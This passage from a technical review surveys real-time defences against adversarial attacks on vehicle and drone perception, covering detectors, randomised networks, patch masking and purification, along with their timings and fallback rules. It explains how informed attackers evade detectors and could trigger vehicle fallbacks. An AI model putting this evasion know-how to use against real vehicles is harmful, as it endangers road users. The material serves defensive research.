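| Forwards, with a fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The 2% overhead claimed in the abstract is for AlexNet, which has eight layers. On the 18-layer network, even the fastest version roughly doubles the time, so a classifier that takes 20 ms would need 42 ms and exceed the frame interval. These overheads come from a detailed simulation of the chip.

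Checking fewer layers may be a better compromise. On AlexNet, the sorting method took 1.1 times as long as classification alone when it covered only the last three layers, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its average AUC over all layers was 0.94. The paper reports a similar trend for ResNet18 but gives no figures.

Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector, Ptolemy. Path selection has no useful gradient, so they changed each image until its activations resembled those of a normal image from another class. This made detection harder, especially when the attack covered more layers, but Ptolemy still caught many attacks.

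However, an attacker only needs to bring the right units above the threshold, which leaves much more freedom than matching every activation. The team's attack had to make large changes, with a mean squared error of 0.007. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 21 brightness levels. This result is only weak evidence of robustness, because an attack on a smooth approximation of the path might succeed with smaller changes.

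### Measuring the power supply

A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses this to detect adversarial inputs without access to the classifier's activations. Its example is a manufacturer that buys a driver-assistance camera system under a licence that does not let it inspect the neural network.

AdvScan records the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply while the classifier computes its last layer. It filters out most of the noise and calculates how strongly the recording correlates with a stored recording for the predicted class. The defender has already computed this correlation for about 100 normal inputs of each class. A statistical test compares the new value with the normal ones and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the input is harmless. AdvScan flags the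 input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

Paul and Zuzak tested the method on two microcontrollers (small, cheap processors) with three classifiers for digits, small photographs and spoken words. In 318,400 tests, it missed 40 adversarial inputs and flagged no harmless ones. Analysing a recording on the microcontroller itself added about 1.65 ms. Sending the recording to a second processor brought the total, using calculated transfer times, to 12.6 ms over a fast connection and 871 ms over a slow one.

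Some details in the paper do not add up:

- The classifier supposedly takes 0.96 ms. At the stated operating frequency of 26.25 MHz, that is about 25,000 clock cycles, but one of the three classifiers, ResNet-20, needs tens of millions of multiplications per image. The figure may cover only the last layer or a smaller model.
- The printed formula for the statistical test, applied literally to 100 normal recordings, would flag more than half of all harmless inputs. The team must have used a different calculation to get no false positives.
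- The microcontrollers take about five million samples per second, which is too few to represent a 26.25 MHz signal directly. The paper does not explain how its 26.25 MHz filter works on these samples.

The analysis time of 1.65 ms does not depend on the size of the classifier, so it is more reliable than the total. If the threshold works as intended, it flags one harmless input in 100,000, or about one an hour at 30 frames per second. Temperature changes and ageing can alter a device's power consumption, so the defender has to recalibrate from time to time.

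Paul and Zuzak also tested the detector against an attacker who knows the threshold and weakens the perturbation until the detector stops flagging the input. In 500 trials for each type of attack, no input both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. But this attacker only shrank the perturbation and never changed its direction to make the power consumption look normal. Since the method relies on activations affecting power consumption, an attacker could try to imitate the last-layer activations of a normal image.

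The table compares the five detectors. None of these times comes from a computer that was driving a car or flying a drone.

| Detector | Source of the timing result | Added time | False positive rate | Attack designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNeuron | Desktop computer | 0.86 ms per image in a batch of 64 | 5% | Regained 53% of the original success rate |
| Taboo Trap | Count of operations | No extra multiplications | Under 1% | Not tested |
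| GERALT | FPGA board | No milliseconds given | Not given | Not tested |
| Ptolemy, fastest version | Simulated chip | 2% on AlexNet, 110% on ResNet18 | AUC given instead | Harder to detect, but not tested with a close approximation of the path |
| AdvScan | Microcontroller boards | 1.65 ms | None in the test | No evasion, but the attacker only weakened the perturbation |

### Checking whether an object behaves like its label

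A car's tracker already follows each object from frame to frame. A sticker may make the object detector label another car as a pedestrian, but the object still moves like a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which uses this mismatch to detect attacks. A small network predicts an object's class from the position and size of its box in recent frames, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the object detector's label.

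The published version reads the last ten boxes, so its input is only about 40 numbers. If an object has been in view for at least ten frames, the detector can raise an alarm as soon as the label changes, because the earlier boxes show how the object moves. For a new object, ten frames take a third of a second to arrive, during which a car at 30 m/s travels ten metres. The computation may therefore fit easily into one frame interval, but collecting the evidence for a new object takes much longer.

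In real-world experiments with patches shown on screens and by projectors, Man and colleagues detected 96% of attacks on average. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a less favourable independent test, using 147 sequences in which an attack made an object detector mistake cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard achieved an F1 score of 0.781, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, both would be about 78%.

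PercepGuard can only catch attacks that make an object's label disagree with its movement. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's box slightly, so that the car mispredicts where the object will go. The label stays correct, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

Other checks compare more kinds of evidence. VOGUES, by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), checks whether separate programs give consistent results for an object. For a tracked person, it compares the tracker's box with the object detector's box and examines whether the person's limbs move naturally. The limb check needs a network that estimates body positions, which many vehicles would not otherwise run. VisionGuard uses the vehicle's own motion, predicting its next state from earlier ones and raising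 an alarm if the measured state differs too much.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested all three checks on drones that follow a person. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker draw too small a box. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. The table gives the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged across four trackers.

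| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not tested | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the checks | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to look consistent | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard raised hardly any more alarms during the consistent version of the attack than during normal tracking. VOGUES raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the consistent attack, so its alarms at that setting were no use for telling the two apart. Making the attack consistent weakened it only a little. Against one tracker, its success score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% in the PercepGuard test and to 69.4% in the VOGUES test.

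These results come from recorded videos, although Xie and colleagues also showed that the umbrellas can deceive real drones. They had to rebuild an unreleased part of VOGUES and adapt the system from tracking several objects to tracking one, so the original might do better. The test of VisionGuard is even weaker, because although the attack evaded it at every threshold, this was only in a simulator and on one sequence of about 130 frames.

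Muller and colleagues report that attackers who know about VOGUES need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. This seriously hinders attackers who must keep their changes invisible, but it matters much less for attacks that use a printed umbrella, which can have any colours.

A consistency check can also use lidar. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents a method that predicts where objects should appear in the next scan and compares the prediction with the actual scan. An attacker who creates a false car by sending fake laser reflections must also make it move plausibly. The prototype had a detection success rate of 98% for false cars and a recall of 91%. It processed 41 scans per second, or one every 24 ms, which is fast enough for a lidar that delivers ten scans per second.

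A check that compares camera and lidar data should be harder to evade, because the attacker has to alter both in the same way. A sticker can change the camera image without changing the distances that the lidar measures. The comparison adds little processing time if the vehicle already matches camera objects with lidar objects. However, the two sensors rarely record at exactly the same moment, and rain or distance can make their readings differ without an attack. A check that tolerates these differences will also miss attacks whose effects fall within the tolerance.

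Using the tracker's memory can reduce false alarms. A tracker keeps an object for a set number of frames after the object detector loses it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) therefore proposes counting only disturbances that last longer than that period. The rule suits attacks that make objects disappear, since a shorter disappearance has no effect on the tracker. It is riskier for attacks that shift a box or create a false object, which can affect the car's plan sooner.

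It is still hard to make this kind of defence both robust and fast. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning about an object and describes a pressing need for more robust defences that still run in real time.

### Running a cheap test before an expensive one

The combination of a quick, cheap test for every frame and a thorough, expensive one for suspicious frames is a cascade. If the cheap test takes c₁, the expensive test takes c₂, and a share q of frames needs both, then

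mean time = c₁ + q · c₂

worst-case time = c₁ + c₂

With the earlier times of 1 ms and 40 ms, reducing q from 5% to 2% lowers the mean from 3 ms to 1.8 ms, but the worst case is still 41 ms, which is longer than a frame interval.

A cascade raises fewer false alarms because both tests have to flag a frame. Suppose the fast test flags 2% of harmless frames and the slow test flags 5% of those. The cascade then flags 0.1% of harmless frames, which at 30 frames per second is 108 false alarms an hour, compared with 2,160 for the fast test alone. The cascade also misses more attacks. If each test catches 90% of adversarial frames and their errors are independent, the cascade catches 81%.

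Co and colleagues suggest using HyperNeuron as the fast test in a cascade. The slower test could be SentiNet, a patch detector with a slightly higher detection rate of 98.5%. But the slower test must also meet the deadline, and SentiNet takes about two seconds on similar hardware, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres.

An attacker can control q. If the defence has 8 ms per frame, its mean time of 1 + 40q ms stays within this limit only if q is at most 17.5%. An attacker who makes more than about one frame in six look suspicious creates a backlog that keeps growing. Even a single suspicious frame makes the defence 33 ms late.

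*TrackShield* (2026) describes the closest existing countermeasure, which protects trackers instead of cascades from attacks that overload them with false objects. It monitors numbers that the tracker already has, such as how many objects it is following and how fast that number is growing. When the load rises, the defence limits new objects in stages, removes objects that are recent or poorly matched, and caps the number of detections that the tracker has to compare. A cascade could similarly cap the number of slow tests, but decoys could use up the cap, as described earlier.

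A defender can avoid missed deadlines by spreading the slow test over several frames. After the fast test, 7 of the 8 ms remain, so a 40 ms test takes six frames and gives its result almost 200 ms later. Until then, the car has to treat the frame as suspect. If more suspicious frames arrive during that time, they have to wait or go without the slow test.

A second processor could run the test without interruption and return a result after about 41 ms. It could handle at most 25 suspicious frames per second, so an attacker who makes all 30 frames each second look suspicious would still overload it.

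If the slow test runs on a fixed schedule, an attacker cannot control the workload. With 7 ms available per frame, the defence could run it on every sixth frame, whether or not that frame looks suspicious. The slow test would then run at least once during any attack that lasts six frames, but it might not run during a shorter one. The fast test would still run on every frame.

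## How can a suspect input be handled before the next decision?

When a detector flags a frame, the model's label may be wrong, and the car has no other label to use. If the frame shows a stop sign with a sticker on it, the car still has to decide whether to stop. Some defences try to recover the correct label before the car's next decision by changing the model, covering the suspicious part of the image or cleaning the whole image. If they fail, the car needs a safe way to continue without a label.

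### A new set of networks for every frame

An attacker usually prepares a sticker or perturbation in advance, using a copy of the model. The attack may fail if the car's model has changed by the time the car encounters it. Retraining is too slow to change the model before the next decision. One earlier system needed 45 minutes to retrain 20 small networks on a Jetson AGX Xavier, which is less powerful than the Jetson AGX Orin.

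*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of other networks. Once trained, the hypernetwork turns a list of random numbers into a new traffic-sign classifier in about 0.1 ms on the same computer. For each sign that an object detector finds, Sardino generates an ensemble of N classifiers and lets them vote. If enough of them agree, Sardino accepts their choice. Otherwise, it flags the sign and passes it to a human operator.

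The size of the ensemble depends on the time left. If the camera delivers x frames per second, the object detector takes t seconds and the frame contains k signs, the time available for each sign is

(1/x − t) / k

At 30 frames per second, if detection takes 12 ms and the frame contains two signs, Sardino has about 10.7 ms to classify each sign. A small program predicts how long an ensemble of each size would take, based on how busy the graphics processor has been. Sardino then chooses the largest ensemble that fits in that time, up to 100 classifiers.

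Song and colleagues first tested an attacker who has the training data and builds adversarial examples on a separate network. With a false positive rate of about 2%, Sardino stopped 96.3% of FGSM attacks, 97.5% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, 91.5% of universal perturbations and 88.2% of patches. The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because universal perturbations fooled even the attacker's own network on only 45% of images, and patches on only 33%.

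All four figures also count a flagged image as a success, on the assumption that the operator always labels it correctly. No operator can do that in 33 ms, so the figures overstate how often the car would have the right answer in time.

Sardino's protection depends on keeping the current ensemble secret. An attacker who obtained the exact classifiers in use fooled the system 52% of the time at a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who had only the hypernetwork, and so had to craft inputs using other classifiers it generated, did much worse. Song and colleagues did not test Sardino against the stronger attacks that counter randomised defences by averaging over many random draws.

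The team also drove the system around Singapore in runs of about 30 minutes, with up to nine objects in a frame. The average time per frame was 33.0 ms against a target of 33 ms, 40.4 ms against 41.7 ms, and 50.5 ms against 50 ms. Averages this close to the targets mean that many frames finished late, though probably not by much. In a test on recorded video, the largest deviation was about 2 ms. The team measured only timing on the drives and included no adversarial signs.

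An attacker could also exploit the formula for the time per sign. Each extra sign leaves less time for the others, so a few posters that look like traffic signs would shrink the ensemble protecting the real sign.

Another drawback is that nobody has tested the particular classifiers a car is using at any moment. Checking 100 of them on 4,410 images takes 7.2 seconds, so a manufacturer that required this check could not change the classifiers with every frame.

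### A different route through one network

Running many classifiers takes a lot of computation, and Sardino's are small, with only two convolutional layers. *Dynamic Layer Routing Defense for Real-Time Embedded Vision* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents LeapNet, which uses one larger network and skips different parts of it each time. It works with ResNets, where a shortcut carries the data around each block of layers, so the network can still produce an answer when that block is skipped.

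In LeapNet, a small decision network takes the image as input and gives each block a probability of being run. LeapNet then runs or skips each block at random according to its probability. If three blocks have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, the chance of running only the first is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. With N blocks there are 2ᴺ possible routes, and the attacker does not know which one the next frame will take.

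The probabilities need careful training. Skipping blocks purely at random reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy on clean traffic signs from 97.7% to between 7% and 10%. LeapNet's training rewards a correct answer with 1 minus the square of the share of blocks used, and penalises a wrong answer. Another term is meant to keep the routes unpredictable, but as printed it would make them more predictable unless its coefficient is negative, so the formula probably contains a sign error.

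The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under FGSM. Unlike the static attack, the adaptive attack takes the defence into account. BlockDrop also skips blocks but always uses the same route for the same image.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, static | CIFAR-10, adaptive | Traffic signs, static | Traffic signs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Fixed route (BlockDrop) | 61.7% | 35.8% | 85.6% | 22.3% |
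| Random route (LeapNet) | 61.0% | 57.7% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Randomness helped against the static attack, where BlockDrop did best on traffic signs. But BlockDrop did worse than no defence once the attacker knew about it.

The results against stronger attacks are less certain. In one comparison, random routes raised accuracy by 33.9 percentage points under PGD but only 3.5 under FGSM. If the route changes between PGD's steps, the gradient changes too, and PGD may therefore have missed adversarial inputs that still existed. Averaging the gradient over many routes would have helped to check this, but Ma, Luo and colleagues do not mention doing so. LeapNet also beat Sardino against most attacks, but Sardino used a much smaller network.

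LeapNet cut a ResNet-18's time per image on a Jetson Orin from 10.6 ms to 6.8 ms, which includes 1.3 ms for the decision network. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 98.5% to 97.3%.

A second version, LeapNet-2, takes a target time as an extra input and skips more blocks when time is short. The team tested it outdoors in a vehicle with a Jetson Orin. With an average of five objects per frame, the system ran at 13.8 frames per second using an ordinary ResNet-18 and close to the required 30 using LeapNet-2.

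It did so by running fewer blocks, as few as 9% in the most demanding setting. In a separate test on clean signs, accuracy was nearly 90% with 20% of the layers and 60% with almost none. An attacker could therefore weaken the classifier by adding objects to the scene, as with Sardino.

LeapNet-2 also meets its target only on average, because the time for each frame depends on the random route. The team suggests that later frames could skip more blocks to make up for a slow one. This would steady the frame rate, but the slow frame's answer would still arrive late. Like Sardino's drives, the outdoor tests measured speed and not resistance to attack.

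### Object detectors that disagree about a patch

Sardino and LeapNet classify signs that an object detector has already found. If a patch hides a sign from the detector, the classifier never receives it. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to protect the detector itself. Qun Song and Rui Tan co-wrote all three papers, so the results are not independent.

A standard hypernetwork for YOLO-small, the object detector in most of the tests, would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector. AdROD keeps the detector's trained weights and generates only a correction to them:

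Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is a layer's weight matrix, B has four columns, and A has four rows. For a 256 × 256 weight matrix, the hypernetwork produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536, which reduces the hypernetwork's size to about 10 million parameters.

AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, in an order set by the same random numbers as the weights. Each generated detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way, whereas the attacker designed the patch for an unshuffled image. Without either change, a patch called SysAdv hid a stop sign or spoiled its detection in 70.5% of test images. Varying the weights alone reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

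The combination also made the detectors much less accurate on clean images, where their mAP50 (a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD has two modes that avoid most of this loss.

AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. A patch rarely affects them all equally, so they tend to disagree more about a real object under attack than about a false detection. AdROD-I keeps the confident detections and the ten candidates with the most disagreement, then combines them with the ordinary detector's results. This brings mAP50 back up to 0.541.

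AdROD-II runs only the ordinary detector until an object it has been tracking suddenly disappears. If the object is still missing after three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until they find it again.

### What the protection costs in λ

Wu and colleagues measure running times in units of λ, the time the undefended YOLO detector takes to process one image, including removing duplicate boxes. A value of 1 means no added time. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the undefended detector processes 66.9 images per second, which makes λ 14.9 ms. The frame rates given for AdROD imply a λ of about 14.1 ms instead.

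| Step | AdROD-I | AdROD-II, under attack | AdROD-II, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating weights, per detector | 0.169 | 0.169 | – |
| Shuffling pixels, per detector | 0.041 | 0.041 | – |
| Running each generated detector | 0.938 | 1.000 | – |
| Watching for lost objects | – | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Merging results | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 13.11 with ten detectors | 5.08 on average | 1.03 |

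The merging figure must include the ordinary detector's run, because AdROD-II needs a full λ for merging even when there is nothing to merge.

AdROD-I runs at only 5.4 frames per second on this computer. AdROD-II runs at 13.9 while under attack, which meets a deadline of 100 ms on average. Its average frame time of 5.08λ corresponds to running between three and four generated detectors. If all ten had to run, a frame would take 13.1λ, or almost 200 ms, which is nearly twice the deadline. An attacker could cause this by making a false object appear and then vanish, because no detector would find it again.

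The next table compares AdROD-I with other defences, with λ = 14.5 ms. The attack is SysAdv, applied digitally to 256 photographs of stop signs.

| Defence | Time in λ | Approximate time | Attack success | Clean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 ms | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1 | 15 ms | 19.0% | 0.539 |
| LGS (smooths areas of high contrast) | 1.1 | 16 ms | 52.1% | 0.472 |
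| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 5.6 | 81 ms | 72.8% | 0.558 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 97 ms | 75.1% | 0.537 |
| AdROD-I | 13.11 | 190 ms | 19.5% | 0.541 |
| ObjectSeeker (tries many masks) | 96.6 | 1.4 s | 65.1% | 0.557 |

The λ ratios depend on the hardware, although the paper calls λ device-agnostic. For example, JPEG encoding runs on the main processor and YOLO on the graphics processor, so a faster main processor would lower the ratio for JPEG.

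On stop signs, adversarial training worked as well as AdROD-I and added no time. But AdROD-I also protects objects it was not specially trained to defend. For patches on people, the attack succeeded 65–68% of the time against the detector trained on adversarial stop signs, but only 9–17% against AdROD-I.

### AdROD on the road and against informed attackers

In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The ordinary detector detected the sign until the camera was 12 metres away, then missed it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

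The results were weaker in a third-party vehicle security challenge, where the sign looked smaller in the image. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 72–76% of frames against the ordinary detector, 22–31% against AdROD-I and about 34% against AdROD-II.

The team also tested attackers who know the system but not its random numbers. These attackers optimised a patch against the ordinary detector and a sample of the generated detectors. The best patch succeeded on 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch optimised without accounting for the defence.

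However, this search was probably too weak to find the best patches. When the attacker sampled ten detectors instead of two, success fell to 15.3%, and the patch fooled even the undefended detector on only 22.2% of images. A larger sample should give the attacker more information about the defence, so a drop this large suggests that the optimisation worked poorly. The 25.7% figure is best read as a lower bound on an informed attacker's success rate.

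AdROD-I and AdROD-II were tested in a driving simulator to see whether better detection leads to safer driving. The car approached an adversarial stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and ran perception 20 times per second. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops, even with a slightly weaker patch than usual. With AdROD-I, the car missed no stops at any tested speed. With AdROD-II, it occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h.

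Since AdROD-I cannot run 20 times per second on the Jetson, the team repeated the test with less frequent perception. AdROD-I still missed no stops, while AdROD-II missed more at 40 km/h when perception ran five to ten times per second. The team describes less frequent updates but does not mention a longer delay before each result. On the Jetson, that delay would be about 185 ms, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about two metres.

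AdROD addresses only attacks on real objects and does not detect false ones. AdROD-II also triggers only when a previously detected object disappears, so it misses a patch that hides a sign from the start. Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors at regular intervals as a safeguard.

### Finding the patch and covering it

If a defence can locate a patch, it can cover it and let the original model process the rest of the image. This takes little computation when the defence searches the model's own early layers. These layers preserve the layout of the image, so unusually strong activations show where the patch is, and the defence can suppress them before they affect later layers.

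*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Rossolini, 2025) develops defences for driving scenes. One gives more weight to the channels that respond to adversarial patterns, then follows the suspicious object from frame to frame and masks it. Tracking should save time because a patch moves only a short distance between frames, so the defence can look mainly near its last position. Rossolini argues that defences for vehicles should focus on physical objects such as printed patches, since an attacker who could edit the camera's digital frames would have simpler ways to cause harm.

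Masking fails if the defence does not recognise the patch. In the AdROD tests, SAC reduced the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but made no difference to any of the four attacks on stop signs. Wu and colleagues explain that SAC is designed for square patches with a fine, noisy texture. A mask also removes whatever lies beneath it, so an attacker could try to hide a real obstacle by placing a suspicious pattern on it.

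Certified masking does not need to recognise the patch. It covers one part of the image after another, runs the object detector each time and combines all the detections. If one of the masks covers the patch completely, the detector's result for that masked image is the same as it would have been without the patch. So if the detector can find a pedestrian in the clean image whichever mask is in place, no patch that fits under one of the masks can hide that pedestrian. This guarantee is proven and holds however the attacker designs the patch.

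Masking requires many runs of the detector, because the defender does not know where the patch is and has to cover every possible position. For example, suppose the image is 640 × 640 pixels, the patch is at most 64 × 64 pixels and each mask is 128 × 128 pixels. Neighbouring mask positions can then be at most 65 pixels apart, or some patches would not be fully covered by any mask. Covering the image takes nine positions in each direction, which makes 81 runs. At 14.5 ms per run, one frame takes about 1.2 seconds.

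ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, is similarly demanding to run, at 96.6λ. Larger masks would require fewer runs but hide more of the scene. ObjectSeeker also did little against the patches on stop signs, probably because masking a patch on a sign also hides much of the sign. Its guarantee applies only to objects that the detector can still find under every mask.

### Cleaning the whole image

Purification removes an adversarial change without first locating it. The strongest methods use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. The defence adds random noise to the picture, which masks the small adversarial change. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier classifies the result. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, and the diffusion model may then turn the pictured object into one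 of a different class.

Each step requires a run of a large network. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on ImageNet photographs using an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. The last column is the total time divided by the number of steps.

| Method | Steps | Time per image | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, eight rounds | 620 | 46.98 s | 76 ms |
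| Lee and colleagues, one round | 200 | 15.88 s | 79 ms |
| DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues | 100 | 4.13 s | 41 ms |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | 37 ms |

NADD is about 43 times as fast as the slowest method, not 47 times as stated in its abstract. A car at 30 m/s travels 32 metres in the 1.08 seconds NADD takes, although Nguyen and colleagues consider this speed far more practical for real-world use. Even a single step takes longer than the 33 ms between frames, and cars and drones are unlikely to carry an H100. The protection is also incomplete. Accuracy was 44.23% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 1/64 of the brightness range. Nguyen and colleagues report this as a record for ImageNet.

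Newer purification methods use fewer steps. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image and says this makes real-time purification feasible. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures six frames in that time, so the method could at best clean an occasional suspicious frame.

*DRIFT* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with lightweight filters and reports 0.4 ms per image, compared with 5.5 to 17 seconds for DiffPure, depending on the amount of noise. The test used a ResNet-50 classifier, which usually takes longer than 0.4 ms to process a single image, so the figure probably covers only the filters or is an average over a batch. If it holds for single frames, this kind of method fits easily into the time available, and the main concern becomes how well it resists attackers who know how the defence works.

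The slowness of diffusion also makes these defences hard to test. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on one that processed only 16 images a day on an A100, another data-centre graphics card. Purification may therefore seem strong partly because attacking it takes so much computation. Faster purification also reduces the computation needed for an attack, and an attacker who needs only one good sticker may be willing to wait a day for it.

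Purification works better against small changes spread over the whole picture than against patches. A patch can be as strong as the object's real features, so noise that hides the patch is likely to hide the object too. JPEG compression, a much simpler way of discarding small details, had almost no effect on patches in the AdROD tests.

### When no reliable answer is available

Any of these methods can fail to produce an answer. If AdROD-II cannot find a missing object again, it issues a warning and switches off its extra detectors. The warning may mean that an attack has succeeded or that the object was never there, so the vehicle has to take an action that is acceptable either way.

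The mildest response is to rely on earlier frames. In the outdoor test of AdROD, the ordinary detector detected the stop sign from 20 to 12 metres away. A car that had stored the sign's position could have stopped without detecting it again. This works well for fixed objects, but a pedestrian's predicted position becomes unreliable within seconds.

Other sensors can supply some of the missing information. Lidar and radar still detect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera, but they cannot determine the speed limit on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A map may include the speed limit and the position of the traffic light, but not its current colour.

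Slowing the car gives every other method more time. It also shortens the braking distance, for which Ma, Luo and colleagues cite typical values of 9 metres at 40 km/h and 67 metres at 110 km/h. The camera also captures more frames before the car reaches an object. At 30 frames per second, it takes 50 pictures of a sign 50 metres ahead if the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and 150 if it is travelling at 10 m/s.

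Handing control to a person takes much longer than one frame. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

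At 60 km/h, the top speed in the regulation's original version, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and its camera takes 300 frames. The car then needs another 35 metres to stop. A handover therefore cannot replace a defence that works within a frame, because the car needs usable perception until the driver responds or the car stops.

A driverless taxi has no human driver who can take over. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, highly automated vehicles should reach a "minimal risk condition" on their own, for example by stopping at the side of the road.

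Drone rules focus on lost connections and loss of control. EU Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to restore a lost data link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation rules requires the pilot of a small drone to ensure that it poses no undue hazard if the pilot loses control for any reason.

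Whether a drone should hover or land depends on which of its sensors are still reliable. Hovering drains the battery and requires a reliable position estimate, which a drone that navigates by camera may not have during an attack. Landing requires a clear patch of ground, and the drone may need the same camera to find one.

These rules were written for faults, absent drivers and lost links, and they set no threshold for how suspicious a camera image must be before a vehicle changes its behaviour. The manufacturer has to set one, and an attacker can exploit it because an input only has to look suspicious to trigger the fallback.

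An attacker who can do this at will can stop a car in a motorway lane, where it blocks traffic and risks a collision from behind, or force a drone to land where someone can steal it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Repeated false requests to take over may also teach drivers to ignore real ones.

A more sensitive detector makes such attacks easier, and attackers gain more from them when the response is more drastic. It therefore makes sense for a single suspicious frame to cause only a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, and for an emergency stop to require confirmation from later frames or another sensor. Switching to another sensor is also risky, because an attacker who can send false lidar signals might deliberately trigger the camera's alarm to make the car rely on the lidar.

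## Why have detectors with high scores failed against informed attackers?

A vehicle can switch to a safe response only if its detector raises an alarm. An attacker who knows how the detector works will try to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. Detectors that flag nearly every adversarial input in ordinary tests have often missed almost all of the inputs made by such an attacker.

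An ordinary test takes adversarial inputs from a few standard attack programs and counts how many the detector flags, so the score measures only how well the detector handles the inputs those programs produce. An informed attacker searches for an input that the detector misses, and needs only one. A detector that flags 99% of the adversarial inputs around a picture gives little protection if a search can find the other 1%.

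### The joint objective

Let s(x′) be the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker wants an input x′ within the perturbation budget that meets two conditions: the classifier gives it a wrong label, and s(x′) is below τ. The usual approach is to combine both goals in one quantity and run a gradient attack on it:

maximise J(θ, x′, y) − λ · s(x′)

The number λ sets how heavily suspicion counts. The failed attack on the LID detector had this form.

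The large number of adversarial directions around most pictures may explain why an attacker can often fool the classifier and the detector at once. Suppose that the loss and the detector's suspicion score are both linear near the picture. Let u be the direction in which the loss rises fastest, v the direction in which suspicion rises fastest, both of length 1, and c their inner product. If c is positive, a step along u also raises suspicion. The attacker can avoid this by stepping along u − cv, which removes the part of u that lies along v. Suspicion then stays the same, but a step of a given length raises the loss only √(1 − c²) times as much. To raise the loss by the same amount as before, the step must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long, which is 25% longer if c is 0.6 and about seven times as long if c is 0.99.

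Each measurement the attacker wants to leave unchanged rules out one direction of perturbation. The LID detector for CIFAR-10 used 26 values, one per layer, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If the 26 directions were random, avoiding all of them would raise the perturbation budget the attacker needs by only about 0.4%. In practice they are not random, because designers choose measurements that respond to attacks. However, the attacker only has to keep the score below the threshold, which is easier than keeping it constant.

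This explanation relies on a linear approximation, and the studies below did not measure c, but their results can test its predictions. Evading a detector should usually take a somewhat larger change to the picture, and it should get easier as the budget grows. A detector could still resist if its suspicion score rose whenever the classifier's answer became wrong, because c would then be close to 1.

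### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know about the detector, the second knew everything about it, including its parameters, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy on other data. The table shows results for the first two. Its last column compares the average l2 change needed to fool the classifier alone with the change needed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

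| Detector | Dataset | Flagged when the attacker was unaware | Change needed: classifier alone → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines activations | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Detected the attack, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
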